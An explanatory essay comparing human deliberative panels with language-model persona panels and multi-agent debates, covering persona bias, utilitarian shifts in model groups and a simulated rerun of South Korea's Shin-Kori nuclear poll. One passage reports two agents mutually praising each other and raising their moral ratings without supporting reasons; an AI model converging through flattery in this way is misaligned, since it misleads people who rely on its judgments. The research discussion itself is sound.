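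Britain's Democracy Matters project ran two assemblies in different cities in 2015, one with politicians and one without. Citizens in the mixed assembly were more likely to feel that some members dominated, and they mostly meant the politicians. But the assemblies lasted only two weekends, whereas the Irish members had more than a year to get used to one another.

A Finnish experiment came closer to isolating the effect of politicians. Värttö, Jäske and colleagues, in *The Development of Democratic Attitudes and Civic Virtues in a Deliberative Mini-Public*, describe an online panel on transport in Turku in May 2020. The organisers randomly assigned 171 citizens to 21 groups. Ten groups had only citizens, and eleven also included local councillors, nearly always two from different parties. The councillors' presence made no difference to how citizens rated the discussion or how inclusive they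 thought it was, and 77% of the citizens who met councillors said this helped them understand the topic.

Citizens in the mixed groups also became a little more confident that the political system responds to people like them. Their average rose by 0.12 on a four-point scale, compared with 0.01 in the other groups. But Värttö and colleagues measured civic attitudes, not views on transport, so their results don't show whether the councillors changed anyone's conclusions about cars and cycle lanes.

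### Speaking more without persuading more

Members of almost every panel differ in sex, race and education, and critics have long argued that deliberation rewards the habits of the privileged, such as formal reasoning. In May 2021 an online deliberative poll called Shaping Our Future brought together 664 young Americans, most of them recruited through colleges, in groups of about ten with automated moderation. Researchers can use its transcripts and surveys to compare how much participants spoke with how much they persuaded others.

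Advantaged participants spoke more. With other traits held constant, men spoke for 34% longer than women on the first day and 54% longer on the second, and white participants spoke for 22% and 27% longer than other participants. Men, white participants and the better educated also made more contributions that gave a reason for or against a proposal. Participants educated below bachelor's level were more likely to say nothing on the first day, but on the second, when the topics were a climate jobs programme and economic inequality, those who spoke did so for 26% longer than students taking a bachelor's degree.

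The talking gave advantaged members very little influence. If a group's average opinion drifted at random, it would move towards the starting position of its advantaged members about half the time. It did so in 48 to 58% of cases, depending on which of eleven definitions of advantage is used. For men, the figure was 55% of 448 combinations of group and issue. That is slightly more than chance would produce, but one or two such results are unremarkable among eleven overlapping comparisons.

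Participants didn't reliably follow the most vocal and articulate quarter of their group either. The distance between a person's opinion and the opinion of these members had a significant overall effect on how that person's views changed for two of eight proposals. People moved closer to the vocal members on ranked-choice voting, but the effect was in the opposite direction on a proposal to give vulnerable communities priority in the climate programme. Speaking the way deliberation theorists recommend was therefore a poor predictor of changing other people's minds.

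This may not apply to every panel, because the sample wasn't representative and a room full of students probably has smaller differences of status than a citizens' assembly. Structure may matter too. Humphreys, Masters and Sandbu reported in 2006 that well-educated group leaders swayed people with less schooling in an unstructured public consultation in sub-Saharan Africa. Karpowitz and colleagues found in 2024 that jurors of colour changed their opinions more often than white jurors, which altered verdicts. Jurors usually have to agree on a verdict, so they are presumably under much more pressure to give way than participants in a deliberative poll.

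### Personas that judge everyday quarrels

Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Socratic Debates*, varied six traits at once among language-model personas and had them argue in pairs. They used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-235B, which newer models have since replaced. The 131 dilemmas, all about relationships, came from the Reddit forum where users ask whether they behaved badly. For each dilemma, a persona rated who was more to blame, from 1 (strongly the narrator) to 5 (strongly the others).

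The researchers drew 500 personas at random from the possible combinations of traits. The right-hand column shows the broad pattern for every model except Qwen, which behaved differently.

| Trait | Values | Effect on verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 20, 30, 40, 50 or 60 | Older personas blamed the narrator slightly more |
| Gender | Male, female or non-binary | Male personas blamed the narrator more |
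| Country | China, United States, Brazil, France, Nigeria or India | Chinese personas blamed the narrator most, French ones least |
| Social class | Lower, middle or upper | No significant effect |
| Political ideology | Left or right, libertarian or authoritarian | Authoritarian right blamed the narrator most, libertarian left least |
| Personality | High or low on one of five standard traits | Conscientious personas blamed the narrator more, open and agreeable ones less |

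Ideology and personality had the strongest and most consistent effects. They changed how much blame the narrator received, but not whether the narrator or the others received more. In three of the four models, every category of persona leaned towards blaming the narrator, and so did the model with no persona. The fourth, Qwen, more often blamed the others. This is a clear case of base-model lean, so a panel's majority verdict could depend more on the choice of model than on the choice of personas.

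Some differences between personas may also be no larger than those caused by the order of the two answer options. When Liu and colleagues reversed that order, Llama's average moved from 2.71 (blaming the narrator) to 3.05 (roughly neutral). GPT-4o's moved only from 2.72 to 2.59.

### Which personas persuaded

For each dilemma, Liu and colleagues chose ten pairs of personas that had given conflicting verdicts and had each pair debate. The two agents took turns for up to five rounds, giving a new rating each time, and the debate stopped early if their ratings converged. Libertarian personas reached agreement most often, while authoritarian ones argued for longer and agreed less. Personas high in openness, agreeableness or conscientiousness also agreed often.

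A persona that always gave in immediately would reach consensus every time without persuading anyone. Liu and colleagues therefore also measured self-alignment, the share of agreements in which a persona finished with its own original answer. Personas low in openness, agreeableness or extraversion scored higher on this measure because they were harder to persuade. The libertarian personas are a more convincing example of persuasiveness, since they often reached agreement and also tended to keep their original answers.

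Even this result needs a control, because models' answers vary between runs and the researchers chose pairs whose first answers conflicted. Some of those pairs would probably have agreed if the program had asked them again without a debate. The researchers also told agents in the prompt that they could keep or change their rating and that "intellectual honesty matters more than consistency", which may have encouraged some of them to change it. A sealed monologue, in which each agent reconsiders without seeing its opponent's arguments, would show how much of the change came from those arguments.

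### What the human baseline can show

The only human data in the experiment are votes from the original collection of Reddit dilemmas. Liu and colleagues selected cases in which equal numbers of people had blamed each side, with more than five votes for each. They treat this as a neutral score of 3, but an even split isn't the same as neutrality, since half the voters may have been sure the narrator was wrong and the other half sure of the opposite.

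The baseline is enough to show the models' overall lean towards blaming narrators. It can't show whether any persona resembles the people it is meant to represent, because the collection doesn't record the voters' age, sex, country or politics. No people debated the dilemmas either, so there is no human figure for persuasion.

Liu and colleagues compare their results with published psychology instead. Some of the parallels are reasonable, such as conservative personas valuing loyalty, authority and sanctity more and liberal ones valuing care and fairness, a well-known pattern in surveys of people. The parallel with gender is looser. The researchers cite evidence that men often show more confidence when persuading, which GPT-4o's personas fitted, but those of Llama and Qwen did the opposite. With so many traits, models and published findings to compare, some matches would turn up by chance.

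The wording of the prompts explains some of the patterns. The prompt for a highly open persona included the statement "your views are liberal", and the prompt for a closed one described it as tending to be conservative and lacking intellect, so it is hardly surprising that open personas and liberal ones behaved alike. The prompt for low agreeableness caricatured the trait, describing a person of "distrust, immorality, selfishness". Personality had a whole paragraph in the prompt and social class only a couple of words, which could be why personality had large effects and social class had none. Length can't be the full explanation, because political ideology was also just a label and had some of the strongest effects. The models presumably associate much more with "authoritarian-right" than with "middle class".

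A researcher could test whether the ranking of the traits depends on how much detail the prompts give each one by describing a persona's class in a paragraph and its personality in a single word. If the ranking changed, it would reflect the prompts more than moral psychology.

### What matches between people and personas

Personas resemble people most in their opinions before discussion, when political leanings point to similar opinions in both. Liu and colleagues provide much less evidence on whether a group's membership changes minds in the same way. Among people, that seems to depend on how the organisers run the discussion, on status and on group identity, none of which could have much effect in the persona debates.

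The clearest example is status, which in Shaping Our Future appeared mainly in who spoke and for how long. The personas took strict turns with a target of 200 words, so that inequality couldn't arise. Each agent's prompt also included its opponent's argument but not its opponent's profile. An agent could respond to a confident style, but it couldn't discount an argument because a woman had made it, as Lindell reports that human groups sometimes do. Attaching different profiles to the same argument would test whether models have this bias too. In this design, a persona influences its opponent only through what its prompt leads it to write, much as ADEPT's legal adviser seems to have mattered by bringing up the law.

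Group identity is missing from Liu and colleagues' study simply because they used only pairs that disagreed. A pair has no majority to conform to, and these pairs were not like-minded, as the groups that Schkade and colleagues studied were. Liu and colleagues also kept the instructions about changing one's mind the same throughout, so they couldn't test how rules of discussion affect the outcome.

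A closer comparison would put personas with restrictive and permissive views on immigration into like-minded and mixed panels of eight, with and without the Finnish rules. To resemble the Finns, the restrictive personas would have to move nearly three times as far in mixed panels as in like-minded ones, while the permissive personas hardly moved in either. If both sides moved to the middle, the result would look reasonable but would not match the human one.

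Simulations that use equations instead of language models avoid the problem of prompts but have other problems. Barrett, Gal and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Echo Chamber*, fitted a model of opinion change to survey data from Scotland's citizens' assembly. The model still met their criteria for a realistic assembly when they varied the mix of participants, even with up to 20% committed extremists. But those criteria included participants converging on one opinion and abandoning extreme views, so the researchers had chosen a model in which disagreement tends to fade. The Finnish results are a reason to doubt that the mix of participants matters so little in real groups.

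### How outsiders see the members

Who belongs to an assembly can affect what happens to its recommendations without changing their content. The assemblies in British Columbia and Ontario, held before Ireland's Convention, excluded politicians, and the main parties then stayed out of the referendum campaigns on the assemblies' proposals, which failed. Farrell and colleagues think that including politicians in Ireland's Convention made its recommendations more likely to get a fair hearing.

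Lindell argues that even an assembly that mirrors the population on every important trait lacks legitimacy unless the public trusts its members enough to accept the outcome. She recommends that members talk to people who weren't selected, as members of British Columbia's assembly did.

Adding a politician persona to a panel may show what a politician would say, but it doesn't commit any party to the result. A citizen persona also can't go back to its town and explain to the neighbours why it changed its mind.

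## Group discussion makes both people and models more utilitarian, for different reasons

A group's conclusions can depend on who its members are, but discussion itself may also push the group in a particular moral direction, whoever is in it. Some psychologists have found a utilitarian shift, meaning that after group discussion people are more willing to accept breaking a moral rule to benefit more people. Such a shift could affect how a panel decides whether doctors may take a ventilator from one patient to save another. In 2025 researchers found a similar shift in groups of language models. If the causes differ, though, a persona panel could match people on the standard dilemmas and still disagree with them on others.

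### What happens when people decide together

Anita Keshmirian, Ophelia Deroy and Bahador Bahrami reported the shift in people in a 2022 article in the journal *Cognition*. Marginal Revolution reprinted the main findings in *Many heads are more utilitarian than one* (2021), when the article first appeared online. Groups of four or five people judged moral dilemmas three times: alone, then together, then alone again. They decided whether it was acceptable for somebody to violate a moral principle to benefit the greatest number. The groups' consensus judgments were more utilitarian than the members' individual ones, but the discussion did not change how members answered alone afterward. They had agreed to a verdict they did not necessarily believe, which psychologists call normative conformity.

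If this is right, the shift should depend on how a mini-public records its conclusions. It could appear in the joint recommendations of a citizens' jury but not in the second survey of a deliberative poll, even if the two groups had the same conversation.

Conformity explains why members went along with the group, but not why the groups moved in a utilitarian direction. Keshmirian, Deroy and Bahrami explain the shift by emotion. People were less stressed after responding to the dilemmas together than after responding alone, so discussion may have made breaking a moral rule feel less unpleasant. Sharing responsibility for a decision could have the same effect. Or being with others may have calmed people without much affecting their verdicts.

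Curşeu, Fodor and colleagues (2020), in *"Me" versus "We" in moral dilemmas*, found that the influence of minorities had a significant effect on how utilitarian a group became, while the influence of the majority did not. Minority influence also accounted for the link between how divided the members were at the start and how utilitarian the group was at the end. On this account, a group needs some initial disagreement to shift, which would be a problem for persona panels whose members start out too alike.

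Other studies have found no shift, or a shift away from utilitarian answers. In *Fickle Judgments in Moral Dilemmas*, 119 people gave utilitarian answers 52.9% of the time when they responded intuitively, 43.7% when they deliberated alone and 37.0% when they discussed the question in a group. More than half of the fall came from deliberating alone, so discussion seems to have extended a shift that had already started. The participants came from what the study calls an interdependent culture, and the pattern may differ elsewhere.

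*Adolescents Are More Utilitarian Than Adults in Group Moral Decision‐Making* also found that adults chose the utilitarian option less often in groups than alone. Adolescents chose it about equally often in both settings because similar numbers switched in each direction.

The most direct challenge comes from Germar's *Compromising on Moral Issues*, which reports two preregistered studies. Participants judged ten dilemmas alone, in groups, and alone again. They rated how acceptable the utilitarian and rule-following options were, and whether morality *required* each one. Groups rated both options as more acceptable and less required than individuals had. Germar interprets this as agreement on a least common denominator, because people who disagree about what someone must do can often agree that either choice would be permissible.

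This could explain the earlier finding without any utilitarian shift. Suppose that on a seven-point scale a person gives 3 to sacrificing one patient and 5 to refusing, and that her group later gives them 4 and 6. The preference for refusing is as strong as before, but an experimenter who asked only about the sacrifice would report a one-point shift. Keshmirian, Deroy and Bahrami asked whether the utilitarian decision was acceptable, so their result is open to this interpretation.

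### Separating consequences, norms and inaction

Standard dilemmas can't show why someone gives a utilitarian answer. *More utilitarian judgment in Internet addiction* explains that they use only one of four possible versions, in which a norm forbids an act that would do more good than harm. Someone who approves of the act may care a lot about its consequences, care little about the norm, or have no particular reluctance to act.

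The psychologist Bertram Gawronski and colleagues introduced the CNI model in 2017 to separate these causes. The letters stand for consequences, norms and inaction. The model treats each response as the result of up to three steps:

1. With probability $C$, the response follows the consequences.
2. If it doesn't, then with probability $N$ it follows the norm.
3. If it follows neither, the person chooses inaction with probability $I$ and otherwise acts.

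When a norm forbids a beneficial act, a person can end up acting in two ways. Either the consequences decide, or neither the consequences nor the norm does and the person acts anyway. Adding the two gives

$$P(\text{act}) = C + (1-C)(1-N)(1-I)$$

A person with $C = 0.2$, $N = 0.5$ and $I = 0.6$ has a probability of acting of $0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.36$. If a group discussion raises this probability to 0.48, the cause could be greater sensitivity to consequences ($C$ rises to 0.35), weaker sensitivity to norms ($N$ falls to 0.125) or less reluctance to act ($I$ falls to 0.3).

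If the forbidden act would do more harm than good, following the consequences means *not* acting. The first term drops out, leaving

$$P(\text{act}) = (1-C)(1-N)(1-I)$$

The probability was 0.16 before the discussion. Afterward it is 0.13 if $C$ rose but 0.28 if $N$ fell, so researchers can use this version to tell whether the group now pays more attention to outcomes or less to rules. But cutting $I$ to 0.3 also gives 0.28, so they can't tell less attention to rules from less reluctance to act. For that, they need the two versions in which a norm requires the act, as when a doctor has a duty to treat someone. In those versions, following the norm also leads to acting, which adds $(1-C)N$ to each formula.

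| Probability of acting | Before | $C$ rises to 0.35 | $N$ falls to 0.125 | $I$ falls to 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm forbids it, more good than harm | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Norm forbids it, more harm than good | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Norm requires it, more good than harm | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.58 | 0.88 |
| Norm requires it, more harm than good | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.68 |

Rokosz, Białek and colleagues (2025), in *Moral-dilemma judgments by individuals and groups*, used this approach to compare human groups with individuals. Groups were more sensitive to consequences, but did not differ in sensitivity to norms or aversion to acting. This matches the column where $C$ rises. Such a group is more willing to break a rule when that does more good than harm and a little less willing when it doesn't, so it can fairly be called more utilitarian but not more willing to break rules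 in general.

The result fits poorly with the simplest version of the stress explanation. If discussion made rule-breaking feel less unpleasant, we would expect $N$ or $I$ to fall, but neither did. Perhaps calmer people think more clearly about outcomes, in which case both findings could be correct.

It also conflicts with Germar's explanation. If a group became more accepting of everything, it would approve of acting more often in all four versions, as in the last column, where each probability rises by 0.12. Rokosz and colleagues found no such change. But the two studies didn't measure quite the same thing, because Germar's participants rated two options on two scales, while the CNI model concerns a choice between acting and not acting. The model also has critics, and its fixed order, in which consequences come before norms, is an assumption about how people decide.

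Germar also found, contrary to the 2022 study, that judging together changed what participants later thought alone. Groups tended to move further towards whatever their majority already favoured. If that pattern is general, discussion should make a group of mostly rule-minded people less utilitarian, and some of the disagreement between studies could come from who took part.

### Six language models, alone and in groups

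Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) later ran a similar experiment on language models, reported in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*. They tested GPT-4.1, Llama 3.3, Gemma 3 and three models from Alibaba's Qwen family (Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and QwQ). In the solo condition, a model read a dilemma, wrote an argument and rated how acceptable the act was, from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable). In the group condition, two or three copies of the same model first discussed the dilemma for six rounds. The researchers told the copies to work towards a consensus and to adjust their opinions if the arguments warranted it. Each copy then wrote an argument and rated the act privately. In the main experiment, the copies had names but no ethical theory, age or occupation, so the groups were not persona panels in the usual sense.

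The dilemmas were either "personal" or "impersonal". In one example, a doctor has no legal way to stop a patient who plans to infect other people with a deadly disease. The doctor considers poisoning the patient in the personal version, and pressing a hospital override that will automatically end the patient's life in the impersonal one. Both methods would kill the patient, but poisoning is more hands-on.

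Across all the dilemmas, groups gave higher ratings than solo models, by 0.31 on the logit scale. A shift of $\beta$ on this scale multiplies the odds of a rating at or above any given point by $e^\beta$. Keshmirian and colleagues then separated the two kinds of dilemma:

| Dilemmas | Shift from solo to group |
|---|---|
| Personal, overall | 0.635 |
| Personal, pairs | 0.736 |
| Personal, groups of three | 0.554 |
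| Impersonal, overall | −0.023 (not significant) |

The overall 0.31 is almost exactly the average of the personal and impersonal results, so it doesn't describe either one well. For personal dilemmas, the odds of a higher rating nearly doubled in groups, so if 30% of solo ratings were 4 or above, about 45% of group ratings would be.

The size of the shift varied widely between models, from 0.57 for GPT-4.1 to 1.65 for Gemma 3, with Qwen3 at 1.23 and the other three between 0.68 and 0.80. From the same 30% starting point, the smallest shift is a rise to 43% and the largest is a rise to 69%. GPT-4.1 shifted only in groups of three or four, so a researcher who tested it only in pairs would have found no shift.

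Even a large shift didn't necessarily raise a rating to approval. When the models answered alone, their average ratings for personal dilemmas ranged from 2.66 (GPT-4.1) to 3.56 (QwQ), all below the neutral point of 4. In many cases, the groups' ratings probably moved from clearly wrong to less clearly wrong.

The null result for impersonal dilemmas is evidence that the models did not simply become more lenient about everything, as Germar's groups did. General leniency should have raised the ratings for those dilemmas too. Like the 2022 human study, this one asked only about the utilitarian act, and asking the models to rate the refusal as well would be a better check.

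### Where the shift appears

The human and model studies differed in which judgments changed. In Keshmirian, Deroy and Bahrami's study, discussion shifted the group consensus but not participants' private opinions. The models' private ratings were higher after discussion, so it appears to have persuaded them, whereas people were only going along with the group.

However, a "private" rating means something different for a model. The request for it included the whole discussion, with all the scores the model had already given. A person answering alone also remembers the conversation, but she doesn't have a transcript showing that she gave a 6 several times. Removing the transcript wouldn't make the comparison fairer, because that would return the model to the solo condition.

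In one of the published discussions, two agents rate how acceptable it is for a parent to hand one child over to an enemy doctor for fatal experiments, when the doctor will otherwise experiment on both children. The first agent starts at 2 and the second at 3, and each raises its score in response to the other until both reach 6. In private afterward, one stays at 6 and the other goes up to 7.

The agents give reasons for their early moves: the parent is acting under duress, and refusing would lead to both deaths. They give much less support for the later ones. They praise each other's analysis, keep repeating the phrase "moral resilience" and suggest that their scores may still underestimate the complexity of the situation. But complexity is a reason to be less certain, not to move from 5 to 6. Groups of all kinds tend to converge, which would explain why the two agents' scores ended up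 close together but not why they rose. One transcript can't establish how typical this is, but it suggests that the agents raised their scores partly because they encouraged each other, when arguments should have been the reason.

A model might also become more utilitarian just by writing about a dilemma at length, alone. Keshmirian and colleagues tested this with a self-debate, in which a single model repeatedly criticised and revised its own reasoning. According to Paper Notes' *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, a secondhand summary of the study, the self-debate produced no significant shift. If so, the shift in groups comes from interaction between models, though the self-debate prompt asked for self-criticism rather than consensus, and that wording could account for part of the difference.

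### Why the model groups shift

To find the causes, Keshmirian and colleagues gave the models dilemmas in the four CNI versions. They also used the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, a questionnaire that measures two parts of utilitarian thinking separately. Impartial beneficence is equal concern for everyone, and instrumental harm is willingness to hurt some people for the greater good. Someone who gives generously to distant strangers but would never push anyone off a bridge might score high on the first and low on the second.

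Human groups had changed only in their sensitivity to consequences. The models did not share a single pattern:

- Gemma 3 became more utilitarian only where the act stayed within moral norms.
- GPT-4.1 became more focused on outcomes and more impartial.
- Llama 3.3 consistently preferred the greater overall good, even when this broke a norm.
- Qwen3 and QwQ became readier to endorse acting when it maximised the benefit.
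- Qwen2.5 hardly changed outside the personal dilemmas.

The differences would matter if, for example, a doctor took a ventilator from a patient with good prospects and gave it to one with worse prospects, which breaks a norm and does more harm than good. In the worked example, a human group whose $C$ had risen would be slightly less likely than before to accept this (0.13, down from 0.16), while a model group whose $N$ had fallen would be much more likely to (0.28). If the two patients changed places, both groups would accept the transfer with the same probability, 0.48. A hospital that tested its persona panel only on this second, more familiar kind of dilemma would find that it matched the human group exactly.

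These profiles are less helpful for explaining the original shift. Gemma 3 moved further than any other model on the personal dilemmas, where the act plainly violates a norm, yet in the CNI dilemmas it became more utilitarian only when the utilitarian choice broke no norm. Qwen2.5 shifted on the personal dilemmas and almost nowhere else, so its CNI results don't help explain that shift. There is fairly good evidence that models differ from people and from one another, but the evidence about what caused any particular model's shift is weak.

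Keshmirian and colleagues used software to label the emotions in the arguments. Solo texts contained more language associated with disgust, while group texts shifted towards neutral language and fear. The drop in disgust doesn't show that the stress explanation applies to models, with something like the relief people feel when they decide together, because the software only labels words, and an argument written to win over a colleague will contain less disgust than a first reaction.

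Wu and Deng (2025), in *What Counts Underlying LLMs’ Moral Dilemma Judgments?*, also found that the effects of working with others or being observed depend on the model. All three open models they tested, Qwen-1.5-14B, Llama3-8B and DeepSeek-R1, responded mainly to norms and much less to consequences. Working with others reduced DeepSeek-R1's tendency to favour action, and Qwen-1.5-14B followed norms less closely when it was observed, but neither result amounts to a general utilitarian shift.

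### Adding ethical roles and mixing models

In a follow-up experiment that comes closer to a panel of personas with assigned moral frameworks, Keshmirian and colleagues told some agents to reason as deontologists and others as utilitarians, then compared the first round with the joint result. Pairs of deontologists became more utilitarian by 0.377, while pairs with one deontologist and one utilitarian became less utilitarian by 0.323.

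The first result is the reverse of group polarisation, since the two deontologists drifted away from the theory they shared. The assigned role may have had most influence in the first round, with the model then returning to its usual tendencies as the discussion grew longer and the instruction became a smaller part of the text. Testing pairs of utilitarians would help to check this explanation. If they drifted towards deontology, both kinds of persona would probably be returning to the model's own position.

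The mixed pairs moved away from utilitarian verdicts, so the deontologist must have had more influence than the utilitarian. This may be relevant to Zohny's ventilator debates, in which panels of mixed outlooks seemed more reluctant than the public to let doctors withdraw treatment. The finding that model groups become more utilitarian would suggest the opposite. The link is speculative because Zohny's panels had six members and a ballot of policies. Still, the mixed pairs show that the shift among identical copies is a poor guide to what a panel will do when its members are assigned different moral theories.

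Mixing models had inconsistent effects. Pairs of the same model shifted by 0.29, pairs of different models by −0.30, and pairs of models of different sizes by 1.40. The first two estimates suggest that a panel's designer could cancel the shift by using several models, but the third, taken at face value, means a much stronger shift towards utilitarian verdicts. Keshmirian and colleagues recommend building dissent into groups of AI systems, and the results with ethical roles support this better than the results with mixed models do.

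The choice of dilemmas also limits the comparison. The personal and impersonal cases come from a set that the psychologist Joshua Greene and colleagues published in 2001. Researchers have discussed these cases ever since, so the models' training data probably includes them, along with the standard arguments on each side and perhaps the finding that people respond differently to pushing someone and pulling a lever. A difference in how the models respond to the two kinds of dilemma could partly come from this material. New cases with the same structure would reduce this problem, and allocation questions like those in the Maryland forums would be closer to what a real panel has to decide.

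All six models are also now out of date, and no published study seems to have repeated the experiment with models released in 2026. The size of the shift differed almost threefold between models of the same generation, so there is little basis for guessing how large it would be in current ones. A repeat could give both human groups and persona panels all four CNI versions, and record each member's judgment before the discussion, at consensus and afterwards.

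## The Shin-Kori nuclear poll and its simulated rerun

Keshmirian and colleagues compared people and language models on similar dilemmas, but their models did not represent any particular group of people. Jang and colleagues tried to use models to represent the participants in a real deliberative poll. In October 2017, 471 South Koreans met to consider whether the country should finish building two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6, and about three in five said yes. Jang and colleagues built agents from real respondents' survey records and took them through a shortened version of the same process. With each of the six language models they used, a majority of the agents ended up in favour of halting construction.

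Two other experiments in the same study help explain this failure. In one, personas answered questions from national surveys. In the other, they debated those questions, and controls separated the effect of hearing other agents from other causes of opinion change.

### How the poll worked

Moon Jae-in became president in May 2017 after promising to stop work on the two reactors. By then builders had completed 28.8% of the project, and stopping would have hurt the local economy. In June he announced that a panel of citizens would settle the matter and promised to follow its decision.

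According to Participedia, an online encyclopedia of public participation, the organisers surveyed about 20,000 people by telephone and invited 500 of those who were willing to take part, balancing the group by sex, age and initial opinion of the project. Members then had about a month to study. They received a 70-page sourcebook in which each side argued its case in one chapter, with the opponents' chapter first in half the copies. They could also watch 11 video lectures and send questions to experts.

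The panel then met for three days. In each of four sessions, both sides gave presentations, groups of nine or ten talked for an hour, and every group asked each side one question. Many members complained that an hour was too short for groups that size, especially since they spent much of it working out what to ask.

The organisers surveyed the members four times, and Jang and colleagues used three for their comparison. The last column leaves out undecided members and gives the share of the rest who wanted to resume construction, which makes the surveys easier to compare.

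| Survey | Resume | Halt | Undecided | Resume, among those choosing a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any information | about 37% | about 28% | 35.8% | 57.0% |
| After a month of study | 44.7% | 30.7% | 24.6% | 59.3% |
| After the three-day meeting | 57.2% | 39.4% | 3.3% | 59.2% |

The official result was 59.5% to 40.5% in favor of resuming construction. The figures include no undecided participants, so they seem to come from a question that offered only two answers. Moon accepted the result, and construction resumed.

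In the final survey, 53.2% of the members wanted the country to reduce its use of nuclear energy in the long run, and 35.5% wanted to keep it at the same level. Isozaki (2018), in *Policy Shift of Energy Policy and the 'Public Opinion' in South Korea*, suggests that the members chose to finish the reactors because the country could not switch to renewable energy immediately.

### Who changed their minds

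James Fishkin, who developed the deliberative poll, told Salon (2025) that opinion "moved sharply in favor of building" the reactors. Support across the whole panel did rise by about 20 percentage points, but opposition also rose by about 12 points, and the balance between the two sides hardly changed. Most of the movement came from undecided people making up their minds.

*The Effects and Antecedents of Perceived Fairness in the Deliberative Process* tracks individual members over the three-day meeting. 

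This 2021 study gives the following counts, which differ slightly from the percentages above, probably because the organisers weighted their published results.

| Opinion before the meeting | Halt afterwards | Resume afterwards | Undecided or unsure afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt (153 people) | 147 | 3 | 3 |
| Resume (209) | 8 | 198 | 3 |
| Undecided (109) | 36 | 64 | 9 |

Only 11 (3%) of the 362 people who arrived favoring one side switched to the other. Chung (2020), in *Public deliberation on the national nuclear energy policy in Korea*, also found that most participants kept their initial opinions and tended to judge by their values, especially political ideology. They did become more sympathetic to the other side.

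The effect of the conversations in the real poll is unknown because the 2021 study had no control group to compare with the members. According to *Deliberative Effect and Opinion Changes* (2023), small-group discussion was the part of the process most closely linked to members changing their choice, but the link may run the other way, since someone who has just changed her mind may be more inclined to call the discussion useful.

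The last stage of this poll should be easy for a simulation to match, because agents that started with the right balance of opinion and never changed their answers would have finished within about two percentage points of the real panel.

### Do the personas hold Korean opinions?

Jang and colleagues first compared 640 citizen personas with two national surveys on the environment and the low birth rate. GPT-6-sol's error averaged 31 points per question. When the results were split by sex, age, region and other characteristics, the average error was 29 points, and no group's average was below 21. The personas were close to unanimous on many questions. For example, all of them preferred flexible working to higher parental-leave payments, compared with 61% of survey respondents.

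Besides getting the levels of support wrong, GPT-6-sol's personas did not reliably reproduce which groups were more supportive than others. In 110 comparisons between pairs of groups, the personas matched the direction of the human difference 49 times, reversed it 51 times and tied 10 times. Some of the human differences are small enough to be sampling noise, but where people's answers differed by more than 5 points, the personas matched the direction in only 14 of 39 comparisons and reversed it in 19. For example, personas aged 60 and over were the least likely age group to favour stricter environmental penalties (32%), whereas 53% of Koreans of that age favoured them, slightly more than in the youngest group.

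The personas also lacked variety within groups, as the identical answers from demographically matched personas had shown. Their range of answers was narrower overall. On an environmental question with nine options, the human respondents together chose all 36 possible pairs, while the personas chose 19. The human sample was almost five times as large, which explains part of the difference in range but not the difference in how often two respondents gave the same answer.

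The gap between the personas and the public was about as large when Jang and colleagues gave the personas the surveys' original questionnaires, which asked people to rank several options, instead of a choice between two. On the seven questions they could compare, the gap averaged 31 points, against 29 with the two-way choice. The six models were 23 to 31 points from the Korean public on average, and in a smaller test GPT-6-sol was 33 points from the American public. On abortion, 97% of its American personas took a position that 61% of Americans hold.

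### Debates, monologues and asking again

In the second experiment, each six-agent debate began with three agents on each side, based on their own survey answers. Between 35% and 50% of GPT-6-sol's agents changed sides, depending on the question. To find out why, Jang and colleagues gave the agents the survey again without a debate and ran sealed monologues, in which no agent saw another's turns.

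Re-asking changed some of GPT-6-sol's answers but left the rooms close to an even split, so chance alone did not produce the large majorities that formed in the debates. The monologues also produced large majorities. The table shows how many of the six agents, on average, ended up supporting the first of the two positions, which three agents supported at the start in every room. The last two columns convert the percentages from the survey experiment to the same scale.

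| First position | Debate | Monologue | All personas | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment before growth | 5.70 | 5.70 | 5.4 | 4.1 |
| Stricter penalties before voluntary action | 2.50 | 1.95 | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| Adapting to climate change before energy transition | 5.95 | 6.00 | 5.8 | 4.2 |
| Renewables before recycling technology | 1.50 | 1.45 | 0.7 | 3.1 |
| Childcare before curriculum reform | 5.55 | 5.80 | 4.7 | 3.5 |
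| Tax benefits before cash support | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.7 | 3.4 |
| Easier home loans before reserved housing | 5.70 | 5.55 | 5.9 | 3.2 |

The groups moved towards whichever side most personas had chosen in the survey, whether or not the agents could hear each other. On adapting to climate change, almost every agent that started with the minority view in the wider persona pool switched sides, and almost none of the others did. The same change happened in the monologue, where the agents had no contact, so the debate result doesn't show that three agents persuaded the other three. This looks like the base model's lean taking over once an agent starts to produce arguments.

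The other five models behaved similarly. Across all six, agents changed sides 41 to 50% of the time in debate and 39 to 44% in monologue, so the effect of interaction on how often they switched is at most 11 percentage points for any model. In five models, the 90% confidence interval for the difference in average final count between the two conditions stayed within half an agent of zero. For Qwen-3.8-flash, it ran from 0.16 to 0.68 agents.

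These averages understate the influence of other agents, because that influence could push one room towards a position and another room away from it. Jang and colleagues therefore also compared the conditions room by room and subtracted the difference between two runs of the same monologue:

$$E = |\text{debate} - \text{monologue}| - |\text{monologue} - \text{rerun}|$$

For GPT-6-sol, $E$ averaged 0.32 agents per room, and it was clearly above zero in five of the six models. Hearing others therefore made a small difference.

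Most of the questions also left little room for a larger effect. If a model's agents all end up on one side when they speak alone, a debate can't push them further in that direction. On environmental penalties, the only question that divided GPT-6-sol's personas fairly evenly, $E$ was 1.20 agents. This question also had the largest $E$ in four of the six models. Other agents may therefore matter more on moral questions where the underlying model has no strong lean, and a researcher should check for one before choosing the question.

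The initial mix of views in a room also had surprisingly little influence. On six of seven questions, GPT-6-sol's rooms ended with similar views whether all six agents started on one side, all started on the other or the room was evenly split. In the most extreme case, all six GPT-6-luna agents started out preferring curriculum reform and ended up preferring childcare support. Like-minded groups of people can also move against their initial view. Finnish groups with restrictive views on immigration did so, but they moved only slightly and ended up far from the mixed groups.

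### What happens when agents are reminded of their position

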